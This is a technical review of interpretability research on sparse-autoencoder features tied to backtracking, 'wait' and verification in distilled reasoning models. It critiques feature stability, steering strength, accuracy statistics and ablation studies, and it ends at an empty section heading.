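| Recalling Background Knowledge | "But wait, bacteria have a cell wall made of peptidoglycan", followed by a comparison with plants |
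| Invoking Known Equations | The formula for heat released by cooling air |
| Algebraic Transformation | An equation linking temperature and velocity |
| Numeric Computation | A multiplication with rounding |
| Stating Intermediate Results | "So, the answer is volume." |
| Articulating Intermediate Legal Conclusions | A newspaper's defence against a claim |
| Metacognitive Self-Prompts | "Let me think." |
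| Identifying Additional Factors | "I also think about the ethical implications." |
| Proposing Possible Explanations | How talking to others might improve eating habits |
| Suggesting Possibilities | "Maybe it's B or something else." |
| Acknowledging Uncertainty | "But I'm not entirely sure if I'm missing something." |
| Reevaluation Signals | "Wait, but wait." |
| Validating Reasoning Steps | "That seems right." |

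None of the groups is called backtracking, either for this model or for the other three distilled models. According to the descriptions, "Alternatively" belongs under Suggesting Possibilities and "Wait, but" under Reevaluation Signals. The switch to decimal conversion in the hexadecimal trace would therefore probably fall under Suggesting Possibilities, but being in that group doesn't show whether the model gave up its first method. Verification fits more clearly under Validating Reasoning Steps. Planning is split, mostly between the groups for restating the problem and for saying "let me".

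Many of the groups still look like groups of phrases. Their descriptions list typical openings, and several of the strongest sentences are very short and contain little else. The set also comes from an early layer, where Arad and colleagues found in other models that features mostly detect patterns in the input. The bacteria sentence is weak evidence against this reading, because it contains "But wait" and still ranks highest in the group for background knowledge. But the feature could be tracking biology, and the legal group shows that subject matter does shape the groups.

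### Whether the same groups come back

The random seed used to initialise an SAE can affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed, then matched their features one to one to maximise similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Zhang and colleagues' theorem concludes that every run would find the same directions, so at least one of its assumptions probably fails for such SAEs.

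Venhoff and colleagues ran a similar test on a 15-feature SAE for the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of features had a match with similarity above 0.7, with a range of 80% to 100% for individual pairs of runs. The mean similarity was 0.886. Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries overlap more, so we would expect high overlap at this size. The test used layer 16, whereas the groups published for this model come from a 10-feature SAE at layer 20. There is no corresponding test for a distilled model.

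The 0.7 threshold may also be too easy to pass here. Venhoff and colleagues first tried to measure independence by the cosine similarity between feature directions within one SAE, but dropped this measure because the values were consistently near 1.0. If an SAE's features all point in nearly the same direction, two features from different runs can pass the threshold without corresponding to each other. The test needs a baseline, such as how often the similarity between two different features of the same SAE exceeds 0.7. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of a vision model, recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output.

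Stability is still useful. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model, and compared stable features, which appeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which appeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features. But the stable features included detectors for single words as well as broader concepts. A feature for "wait" could appear in every run, so stability does not rule out dependence on wording.

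### What the dictionary size decides in advance

Stability does not show that the number of groups is right either. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the theory for K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into K groups around K centres. Suppose the data contain three clusters, two of them close together, and K is 2. The best solution merges the close pair every time, so the result is stable but has the wrong number of groups. In the idealized theory, too many groups tend to make the result unstable, while the right number or too few tend to leave it stable. A small SAE differs from K-means because a sentence can activate three features, but a 15-feature SAE that always finds the same 15 features could still have the wrong number of features.

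A narrow dictionary can also blend behaviours that occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when an SAE has fewer features than the data have true ones, it lowers its error by mixing correlated features into one direction. For example, suppose that 40 sentences check a result, 10 of them also change the method, and the two behaviours have perpendicular directions of unit strength. An SAE with room for one direction would have a total squared error of 10 if that direction represented only checking. Tilting the direction to 0.96 parts checking and 0.29 parts changing method lowers the error to about 7. The resulting feature would fire on every check, but steering with it would also push the model a little towards changing its method.

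Chanin and colleagues found much more of this mixing in Gemma 2 2B SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer than in larger ones, though some remained even at 65,536. RISE uses 2,048 features, and Venhoff and colleagues use at most 50. Sentence activations may contain fewer distinct features than token activations, which would reduce the problem, but nobody knows how many they contain.

Venhoff and colleagues state that the dictionary size sets the number of reasoning mechanisms they expect, and that the limit of three features sets how many can occur in one sentence. The dictionary size strongly affects which behaviours get their own feature. For a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, the five groups are numeric computation, conditional reasoning, restating the problem, recalling knowledge and "Metacognitive Markers". The last group covers "Wait", "Hmm" and "Let me break this down step by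 step", so expressions of doubt and announcements of a plan share one feature. When Venhoff and colleagues steer the corresponding base model with these groups, they have no separate way to make it check its work.

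## What happens when features are amplified or suppressed

Researchers test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour by changing the feature's strength while the model reasons and comparing the result with an ordinary run. These changes reliably alter how often the model seems to check its work or change course, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. In several of these experiments, a feature that only promotes certain words could produce the same result as one that controls a behaviour.

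### Choosing how hard to push

Galichin and colleagues replace each activation x with

x′ = x + γ · f_max · d

Here d is the feature's direction and f_max is its highest recorded strength. To set the multiplier γ, they tried values from 1 to 8 with ten features on MATH-500. Values between 1 and 3 changed the output without damaging it much, so they used 2 for every feature.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, also add a fixed amount of a direction, but they choose a separate strength for each feature. They start at 15, lower the strength in steps of one until the model stops repeating itself, and average the resulting strengths over a set of validation examples.

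In their RISE experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead scale whatever amount of the direction the activation already contains:

h′ = h + β · (d·h) · d

Here d has length 1, so d·h is the amount already present. Setting β to −1 removes the direction, and setting it to 1 doubles it. (The paper prints a minus sign in this formula, but the results it lists for each strength only make sense with a plus.)

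The difference between adding and scaling matters most where the feature is absent. Suppose a feature's highest recorded strength is 4. If an activation contains 2 units of the feature's direction, γ = 2 raises the amount to 10, while β = 1 raises it to 4. If the activation contains none, γ = 2 still adds 8, but β = 1 changes nothing. Adding a fixed amount therefore tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour even where the model would never use it.

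Testing a feature at a single strength can also be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a small Qwen model with a feature whose top passages suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave the disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a high positive strength it never gave the disclaimer, and at half that strength it often switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher. The usual checks for repetitive or overlong text also did not flag outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Fang and colleagues push each feature as hard as they can without causing repetition, so some of their steered text could have damage that their check misses.

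### Accuracy and trace length

Of the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had verified by hand, nine raised accuracy on MATH-500 by at least half a percentage point when amplified. Another 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. The researchers then re-tested the nine best features, plus one that shortened the answers, on three benchmarks. This time they took the majority answer from four attempts at each problem. Their table covers seven of the ten features. Converted from percentages into problems solved, the results are:

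| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 (of 500) | GPQA Diamond (of 198) | Trace length on MATH-500 (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 466 | 99 | 3.9 |
| 3942 | 17 | 465 | 92 | 3.4 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 17 | 477 | 103 | 4.1 |
| 16441 | 18 | 475 | 107 | 4.1 |
| 16778 | 17 | 470 | 101 | 4.7 |
| 25953 (exploration) | 18 | 471 | 105 | 4.2 |
| 46691 (reflection) | 17 | 471 | 107 | 4.2 |
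| 61104 (uncertainty) | 20 | 475 | 105 | 3.6 |

The best results are 66.7% on AIME, up from 53.3%, and 95.4% on MATH-500, up from 93.2%. Neither gain is large compared with the sampling error. On MATH-500, a score of 93.2% has a standard error of √(0.932 × 0.068 / 500), or 1.1 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 2.2-point gain is therefore about one and a half standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two.

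That calculation assumes the two runs are independent, although both used the same problems. A paired comparison could be more sensitive, but it requires knowing which answers changed, and the published totals don't show this. The unsteered model missed 34 problems, and the model steered with feature 4395 missed 23. If steering fixed 11 answers and broke none, the gain is almost certainly real. If it fixed 25 and broke 14, the gain could be due to chance.

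The way features were selected further weakens the MATH-500 evidence. If none of the 46 features had any effect and scores varied by about one point from run to run, around 14 features would still beat the baseline by half a point through luck, and only nine did. Galichin and colleagues re-tested those nine on the same 500 problems. Four new attempts per problem would remove some of the luck, but a feature that happened to suit these problems would score well both times.

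AIME and GPQA played no part in the selection, so they are a cleaner test, but they are smaller. On AIME the standard error of the difference is about 12 points, roughly the size of the best gain. All seven features beat the baseline there, but they share a single baseline run. If that run had solved 18 problems instead of 16, only feature 61104 would have beaten it. On GPQA the best gain is eight questions, or 4 points, with a standard error of about 5.

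The baseline may also have been measured differently from the steered model. The same unsteered accuracies and trace lengths appear in the paper's word-banning experiment, where they are labeled as coming from single attempts, not majority votes. If that label is correct, the steered model had four attempts per problem and the baseline had one. The paper also counts a 2.2-point rise from steering as an improvement, but treats a 3.8-point fall on MATH-500 from banning random words as statistically insignificant.

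The effect on trace length is more convincing than the effect on accuracy. Feature 16778 lengthened traces by 14% on AIME and GPQA and by 20.5% on MATH-500. But longer traces do not explain the gains in accuracy, since feature 61104, which did best on AIME, shortened traces on all three benchmarks. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with three of their top features, accuracy stayed flat or fell.

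### Choosing features by the words they promote

Fang and colleagues ask more specifically whether steering can make a reasoning model use a particular strategy. The five strategies they study are restating the problem, planning, exploring a hypothesis, backtracking and verification. Under their definitions, backtracking requires the model to identify a mistake in its earlier reasoning, and verification requires it to check a conclusion with a different method or with specific cases. The switch to decimal conversion in the hexadecimal trace could therefore count as verification, because the model uses another method to test an answer it already has.

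SAE-Steering works on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each model, it uses an SAE with 65,536 features trained on the last layer, and searches those features in two stages.

1. They drew up a short list of keywords for each strategy. The list for backtracking is "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back". For every feature, they estimated its effect on the logits and found the ten tokens it promotes most. A feature passed if at least two of the ten were keywords and each of those had a logit contribution above 0.1. This left 143 features for the Llama model and 357 for Qwen3, less than 1% of the total.
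2. They took 50 partial answers to old AIME problems and had the model continue each one for 512 tokens, once normally and once while steering with a candidate feature. GPT-4o judged whether the steered continuation showed more of the strategy. The feature with the highest success rate became the control for that strategy.

The first stage needs only one matrix multiplication, so it is practical to run on the whole dictionary. It also selects features by their effect on the model's output, unlike ReasonScore, which selects those that fire around reasoning words.

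Fang and colleagues selected the same number of features by logits and by ReasonScore, then checked how many could control a strategy. On the Llama model, 61% of the features selected by logits worked, against 33% of those selected by ReasonScore. On Qwen3 the figures were 52% and 27%. This agrees with Arad and colleagues' finding in Gemma models that features that detect something in the input often have little effect on the output. On these figures, a feature that fires reliably on "wait" has about a one-in-three chance of being useful for steering.

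### Backtracking, verification and planning

In the main test, Fang and colleagues steered 200 partial answers to AIME problems and 200 to GPQA questions, and three language models voted on the outcome. They compared SAE-Steering with three other methods. Logit boosting directly raises the scores of the strategy's keywords. Inserted instructions tell the model what to do partway through its reasoning. In vector steering, a language model marks where a strategy occurs, and the steering direction is the average activation there minus the average activation elsewhere, so no SAE is needed.

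The table gives success rates on AIME, with the Llama model first and Qwen3 second. The last column averages both models and all five strategies.

| Method | Backtracking | Verification | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit boosting | 0.30 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Inserted instructions | 0.21 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.49 / 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Vector steering | 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.62 |
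| SAE-Steering | 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.76 |

The averages combine strategies with very different results. SAE-Steering had its clearest advantage in verification, where it beat vector steering by 19 to 28 points on AIME and by even more on GPQA. For planning, both methods succeeded most of the time and the gap was small. For backtracking, SAE-Steering was far ahead on AIME for Qwen3 and on GPQA for the Llama model (0.78 against 0.61), but the two methods practically tied in the other two cases. With 200 examples, each rate is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction.

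GPT-4o chose the features and was also one of the three judges, which could have favoured SAE-Steering. When Fang and colleagues dropped GPT-4o as a judge and required the other two to agree, SAE-Steering's AIME average fell only from 0.76 to 0.72, and vector steering's fell from 0.62 to 0.58. The success criterion is a bigger concern, because a continuation passes if the judge counts even one extra occurrence of the strategy. Any disturbance changes the text, so some continuations would pass by accident, and without a test of steering with random directions we don't know how many.

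Subtracting the same feature can also suppress a strategy. When Fang and colleagues subtracted the verification feature throughout the Llama model's answers to AIME 2024, the average number of verifications per answer fell from 13 to 9, and the average length fell from about 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. Shorter answers account for part of the drop in verifications, which was 31% per answer but about 19% per thousand tokens. The model solved 13 of the 30 problems, one fewer than before.

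### Repairing wrong answers

To test whether steering could correct mistakes, Fang and colleagues collected wrong answers from both models, added "wait" to the end of the reasoning so that the model would continue, and steered the continuation. A small trained network, which they call a router, picked one of 15 features for each case. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that became right, again with the Llama model first and Qwen3 second.

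| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reflect and answer again | 14 / 10 | 1 / 4 | 3 / 7 |
| Adding "wait" only | 21 / 18 | 1 / 7 | 6 / 5 |
| Adding "wait", then vector steering | 22 / 21 | 2 / 8 | 9 / 8 |
| Adding "wait", then SAE-Steering | 33 / 24 | 6 / 14 | 12 / 12 |

SAE-Steering scored highest in every column, with an average lead of 7 points over adding "wait" alone. This lead applies only to answers that were already wrong, though the paper's abstract describes it as a 7% improvement in accuracy. On MATH-500 the Llama model got 495 of 4,000 attempts wrong, so a lead of 12 points amounts to about 59 more correct attempts, or 1.5% of the total. In practice nobody would know which answers were wrong, so steering would also be applied to correct answers and might spoil some of them, which the experiment doesn't test.

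The table also shows that adding "wait" to a finished but wrong piece of reasoning led the Llama model to the right answer in about a fifth of the MATH-500 cases. A feature that only promotes "wait" could therefore cause real corrections, which makes it harder to tell from the results whether a feature controls the behaviour or only the word.

### Steering between steps

RISE intervenes only at the line break after each reasoning step. Zhang and colleagues applied their averaged reflection vector at five strengths while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B worked on AIME 2025. The average number of reflection steps rose steadily:

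| Setting of β | −1.5 | −1 | 0 (no steering) | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

This clean dose-response relationship also held on questions unlike the mathematics problems used to train the SAE. On GPQA Diamond, amplification raised the number of reflection steps from 53.2 to 62.8, and suppression lowered it to 45.4. Backtracking steps rose from 11.8 to 20.3 with amplification and fell to 6.5 with suppression. However, these counts are totals, so the increases could partly reflect longer answers. Amplification does lengthen the answer in the example the paper prints, a question about polar coordinates. In that example, the model reflects two, four or six times depending on the setting and reaches the same correct answer each time.

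Zhang and colleagues found another vector without using behaviour labels. They weighted every direction in the dictionary and adjusted the weights to make the model as certain as possible about its next token. They call the combination of the highest-weighted directions a confidence vector. Applying it on AIME 2025 cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a loss of one problem in 30.

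A model that solves only seven of 30 problems has little accuracy to lose, and a test this small could easily miss a serious decline, so the result is weak evidence that most of the backtracking was useless. The model may also have kept reconsidering its work without announcing it. The most frequent opening words of steps changed from ones like "Wait" and "Alternatively" to numbers and other calculation tokens, so "suppresses hesitant openings" would describe the vector just as well as "confidence" does. Removing such words can do harm, since accuracy fell sharply under Galichin and colleagues' word ban in a larger model.

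### Is it more than a push towards "wait"?

Amplifying a feature that only promotes the word "wait" raises any count that relies on that word, which could affect the results of both RISE and SAE-Steering. In RISE, GPT-5's labels for reasoning steps mostly match those from a keyword list that includes "Wait". The judge in SAE-Steering reads longer passages but can still mistake a phrase for a strategy.

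The best reply to the objection that SAE-Steering only promotes keywords is that boosting the keywords' logits directly does much worse (0.41 against 0.76 on AIME). In one example from Fang and colleagues, the model has been testing values of a number m. Boosting the word "another" makes it write "let me check m=another value" and keep testing. Steering with the SAE feature makes it write "Alternatively, maybe I can think of another approach" and consider a different idea.

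This is good evidence that the features do more than promote the listed keywords. It is weaker evidence that they control a strategy inside the model, because the SAEs in the main experiments come from the last layer. After that layer the model only normalizes the activation and converts it into logits. Ignoring the normalization, which rescales all the logits together, adding α·d to the activation gives

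new logit of token t = old logit of t + α · (u_t · d)

where u_t is the fixed pattern of numbers the model uses to score token t. Steering at the last layer is therefore itself a form of logit boosting. It shifts the score of every token in the vocabulary, whereas the baseline shifts only a handful.

Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 10 and that u_t·d is 0.3 for "Alternatively", 0.2 for "another" and −0.1 for "So". Steering then adds 3, 2 and −1 to their logits. Relative to a token whose logit doesn't change, "Alternatively" becomes about 20 times as likely, "another" about 7 times as likely and "So" about a third as likely. Raising the probability of many suitable words in this way can produce far more natural text than forcing in "another" wherever it fits.

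The comparison shows that an SAE feature provides a better set of words for a strategy than a short list does. Those words can still change the reasoning, because the model continues from the text it has written. But at the last layer the feature can act only through those words, so the result cannot show that the model itself uses the feature to decide when to backtrack.

The comparison also provides little evidence about "wait" in particular, because the backtracking keywords do not include "wait", "actually" or "alternatively". The logit-boosting baseline therefore never promoted the words that most often introduce a change of course. In Fang and colleagues' example of backtracking, the unsteered model recalls the area of a triangle and works from it. The steered model writes "Actually, let me recall that in the initial calculation" and then recalls the same area. It later rejects a possible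 answer, but much of the visible difference is in the opening phrase.

The same reasoning applies even more directly to RISE, whose steering vectors also come from the last layer and act at the line break, just before a word such as "Wait" would appear.

Steering at an earlier layer would be a better test, since later layers could then use the feature in their own computations. Fang and colleagues found that features from beyond about layer 20 of Qwen3's 36 layers control strategies roughly as well as those from the last layer, but they did not compare logit boosting with steering at those earlier layers. Galichin and colleagues steered at the 19th of 32 layers. In one of their examples, the model has to count the r's in "strawberry". Without steering, it spells out the word and answers correctly in a few sentences. With steering, it writes "Wait" six times, recounts the letters repeatedly,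 wavers between two and three, and reaches the same answer. At least in this example, steering made the model recheck its count as well as write "Wait", although the rechecking did not change the answer.

### Odd behaviour in DeepSeek-R1

Steering a model usually works from the first token of its response. Goodfire found that this failed with the full DeepSeek-R1, where steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suggests that the opening was so common in training that the model treats it as part of the prompt. Its evidence is that tokens with unusually strong activations, which normally appear at the start of a response, appear near the end of this phrase in R1. Anyone who steers R1 from the first token could wrongly conclude that a feature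 has no effect.

Amplifying a feature too strongly normally makes a model fixate on the feature's topic and then produce nonsense. Goodfire also found that with some R1 features, the model instead returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent. For example, a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened R1's thinking about the meaning of life only within a certain range of strengths. Goodfire hypothesizes that the model detects that its activations are disturbed and corrects itself, as it does when it abandons an unpromising approach. The company had not studied either effect systematically.

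Models without R1-style reasoning training can also recover from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used SAE features to steer one such model, Llama-3.3-70B, away from its task. In 3.8% of cases the model stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering was still active. Smaller models did so less often.

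If pushing a model off course can make it write "wait" and start again, an unrelated feature could look like a backtracking feature simply because it disturbs the model. Researchers can check for this by steering with random directions of the same size and measuring how much backtracking results. None of the results above from Galichin and colleagues, Fang and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues includes this control.

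### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAE steering has had a poor reputation outside reasoning research since AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and a zero on any of these makes the total score zero. SAEs did worse than simple alternatives, and plain prompting did best.

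Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They matched features to the tags people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of having a language model describe each feature. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On Gemma 2 9B, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on several groups of topics, though it still did worse than prompting. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for testing a label than for everyday use.

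These results help explain why Fang and colleagues' features did so well. Their method tries dozens of candidates per strategy and keeps the one a judge scores highest. Some of its lead over vector steering may come from this search rather than from any special property of SAE features. Prompting, however, performs very differently in the two studies. It leads on AxBench, but inserted instructions scored only 0.21 and 0.12 for backtracking on AIME. It is evidently easier to get a model to mention baseball with an instruction given before it starts than to make it change its mind halfway through a long calculation.

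Some evidence suggests that SAE features transfer better to new tasks than directions made without an SAE. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to make models reason step by step when the prompt asks for a direct answer. It compares steering with a single SAE feature to steering with a simpler direction, the average difference between activations with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, measured on grade-school mathematics problems. The SAE feature improved accuracy more, and its gains carried over to a broader set of reasoning tasks, where the simpler direction did poorly. The paper suggests that the simpler direction reflects details specific to the mathematics problems.

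Even successful steering does not show that the SAE has found a concept the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trained. On a test of whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves the others alone, these SAEs scored between 0.57 and 0.62, about the same as fully trained ones. A search over tens of thousands of directions can find some that work even if training never adjusted them.

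The pattern of a push matters as well as its size, though. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared suppressing three related features together with pushing along random directions, at strengths that distorted the activations equally. Suppressing the features filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. A similar comparison would show how much of the extra "wait" in a steered reasoning trace is specific to the feature.

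## Removing features and tracing what leads to "wait"

Steering tests whether a feature can produce a behaviour. To test whether the model relies on the feature, researchers remove it and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. Three studies have tried this on distilled models, and only one compared the result with removing random features.

### Producing a behaviour and being needed for it

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common overstatement, in which researchers change some components inside a model, see its behaviour change, and report that they have found the mechanism behind it. The experiment shows only that changing those components is enough to shift the output. Changing other components may work just as well, and the model may behave the same way without the ones the researchers changed.

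Suppose two features both promote the word "wait". Feature A is active whenever the model backtracks, and feature B is almost always silent in reasoning traces. Amplifying either one makes "wait" more common, so steering alone can't distinguish them. Setting A to zero makes "wait" rarer, but setting B to zero changes almost nothing because B was nearly always at zero anyway.

Removing features can also mislead. If two features do the same job and either is enough, removing one has no effect even though the model uses both. Removing features in groups helps with this. Removing a feature that many computations depend on can damage everything the model writes, including the behaviour being studied. Researchers therefore need a control in which they remove random features and check that the behaviour survives.

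A related method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activations are sufficient to produce the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary.

### Scoring every feature in one backward pass

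Removing features one at a time is slow. With 32,768 features, a researcher would have to run the model 32,769 times on every piece of text. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, use attribution to avoid this. Let M be the probability that the next token is some form of "wait". The true effect of removing feature j is

mⱼ = M − M(with fⱼ set to 0)

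and the estimate is

m̂ⱼ = fⱼ · (dⱼ · g)

Here fⱼ is the feature's strength, dⱼ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which lists how fast M rises as each number in the activation increases. One backward pass through the model, the same kind of computation used in training, produces g. Scoring every feature then takes only multiplication.

In the toy SAE, feature 1 had strength 3 and direction (1, 0, 0), and feature 3 had strength 2 and direction (0, 0, 1). If g is (0.01, 0, 0.05), feature 1 scores 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 and feature 3 scores 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Removing feature 3 should therefore lower the probability of "wait" by about 10 percentage points. A feature with a negative score makes "wait" less likely. Inactive features always score zero, so attribution finds only features that are active at that point in the text.

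The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at the same rate all the way to zero, but a probability doesn't change at a constant rate. Suppose the probability of "wait" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for some score z, and a feature adds 4 to z.

| Score z | Probability of "wait" | Estimated drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

In the first row the curve is nearly flat, so the estimate is far too low. In the second row the curve is at its steepest, and the estimate is larger than the probability itself.

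Published checks have found attribution estimates that were too low and others that were too high. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that estimates for SAE features are generally good but sometimes too low, and that a method based on integrated gradients, which takes more computation, improves them considerably. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) tested connections between model components instead of features. Its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. Attribution is therefore a sensible way to shortlist features, which researchers then need to test.

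### Features that raise or lower "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues applied the formula to a crosscoder with 32,768 features, trained jointly on layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. Each feature has one strength per token and a separate direction for each model. They cut off reasoning traces just before the first "wait", scored every feature on the last remaining token, and averaged the scores over 620 traces. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most.

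The promoting features fire mainly on "wait" and "But", words the researchers associate with backtracking. The suppressing features are more varied. One fires on the full stop at the end of a reasoning trace, and another on the final answer to a mathematics problem.

Troitskii and colleagues steered with each of the 100 features at ten strengths. Amplifying a promoting feature often produced "WaitWait…", and steering in the opposite direction made the word disappear. Their best guess is that these features just help produce the word, and they say it is unclear whether the features can trigger any particular reasoning pattern. Consistent with this, when they inserted the features into an unrelated prompt, the promoting features made the model predict "Wait" and similar tokens next, while the suppressing ones gave no clear pattern.

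The published examples cover four features, three of them from the suppressing list. Troitskii and colleagues describe one as returning to the initial approach, one as recalling random knowledge and one as expressing uncertainty. Amplifying the fourth makes the model conclude, and steering it in the opposite direction makes the model try again.

These names are based on continuations of a single prompt, which asks for three prime numbers that add up to 100. The steering is also very strong, since a setting of 1.5 adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the activation. The "uncertainty" text repeats "I don't know", and the "knowledge" text drifts to the news and "Goldlerian Numbers". At a strength of 1.25, the continuations for three of the four features begin with "Wait", so at least two features chosen for lowering the probability of that word did not prevent it.

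Troitskii and colleagues then steered with the same four features on 100 problems from MATH-500. The model's unsteered answers to these problems all contained "wait", and 81 of them were correct. Steering covered only the first 100 tokens of each answer, because steering the whole answer degraded its quality. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged how well each steered answer matched the intended behaviour.

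| Feature | Effect on "wait" by attribution | Correct answers | Median change in length | Judge's score (1–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Lowers | 84 | +28% | 83 |
| 744 | Lowers | 81 | +39% | 58 |
| 25929 | Lowers | 79 | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 | Raises | 61 | +45% | 36 |

The first three accuracies differ from the baseline by amounts well within chance. The fall to 61 is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The judge's scores are mostly modest, although the researchers believe it underrates the match. Every feature lengthened the answers, but this study also lacks a random-direction control, so a push this strong in any direction might do the same.

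Troitskii and colleagues did not check their estimates by removing features, so the study offers only indirect evidence that the model relies on them. The word "wait" is also an imperfect target because its function varies. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. The model is usually extending or reconsidering its reasoning before the jump and double-checking or summarizing after it.

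### Removing thousands of hesitation features

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) removed features and included a control in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek made it from. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the computation of a layer's MLP, which processes each token separately, instead of copying an activation. Hu and colleagues trained transcoders to reproduce only the difference between the two models' MLPs, which gave them about 229,000 features across 28 layers.

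In one example, the model must add up the number bases in which one number divides another. After about 1,100 tokens it correctly concludes that the sum is 70, and its most likely next token is "Wait". Hu and colleagues built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to the next token and to the other features. The largest contributions came from features that promote hesitation words. These received input from "template" features, which fire only on formatting tokens in the prompt. The answer "70" contributed almost nothing, and no feature for verification or uncertainty appeared. Graphs for other occurrences of "Wait" looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model.

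That makes this "Wait" look more like a habit than a response to doubt about the answer. But the graph does not label the base model's own computation, and the transcoders do not cover changes in attention, which moves information between tokens. If the model checks its answer in either place, the graph would not show a verification feature.

Hu and colleagues then removed both kinds of feature throughout the model's answers. There were 4,812 features with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promote most, and 811 template features. In the reverse test, they added the features to a hybrid model that combines the reasoning model's attention with the base model's MLPs and almost never writes "wait".

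| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All features | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without hesitation and template features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid plus template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid plus hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid plus both | 8.2 |

Removing or adding these 5,623 features had larger effects than removing or adding even 50,000 random ones. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it is unsurprising that the model writes "wait" less often without the features that promote it. The results for the template features are more informative, because nobody chose those features for the words they promote.

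Removing both groups also cut the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy did not change on MATH-500, on a set of 40 competition problems or on GPQA Diamond, but it fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. When Hu and colleagues suppressed the same features in the original reasoning model, its answers also became shorter and slightly less accurate. Galichin and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy when they banned ten reasoning words, though their list included words such as "therefore" and "let me". Most of the extra hesitation seems unnecessary on easier problems but may matter on the hardest ones.

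This study provides the best evidence that a distilled model relies on particular features to write "wait". It identifies thousands of these features, which work together with others tied to the prompt's format. It gives no reason to label any one of the thousands "backtracking".

### Suppressing the busiest features

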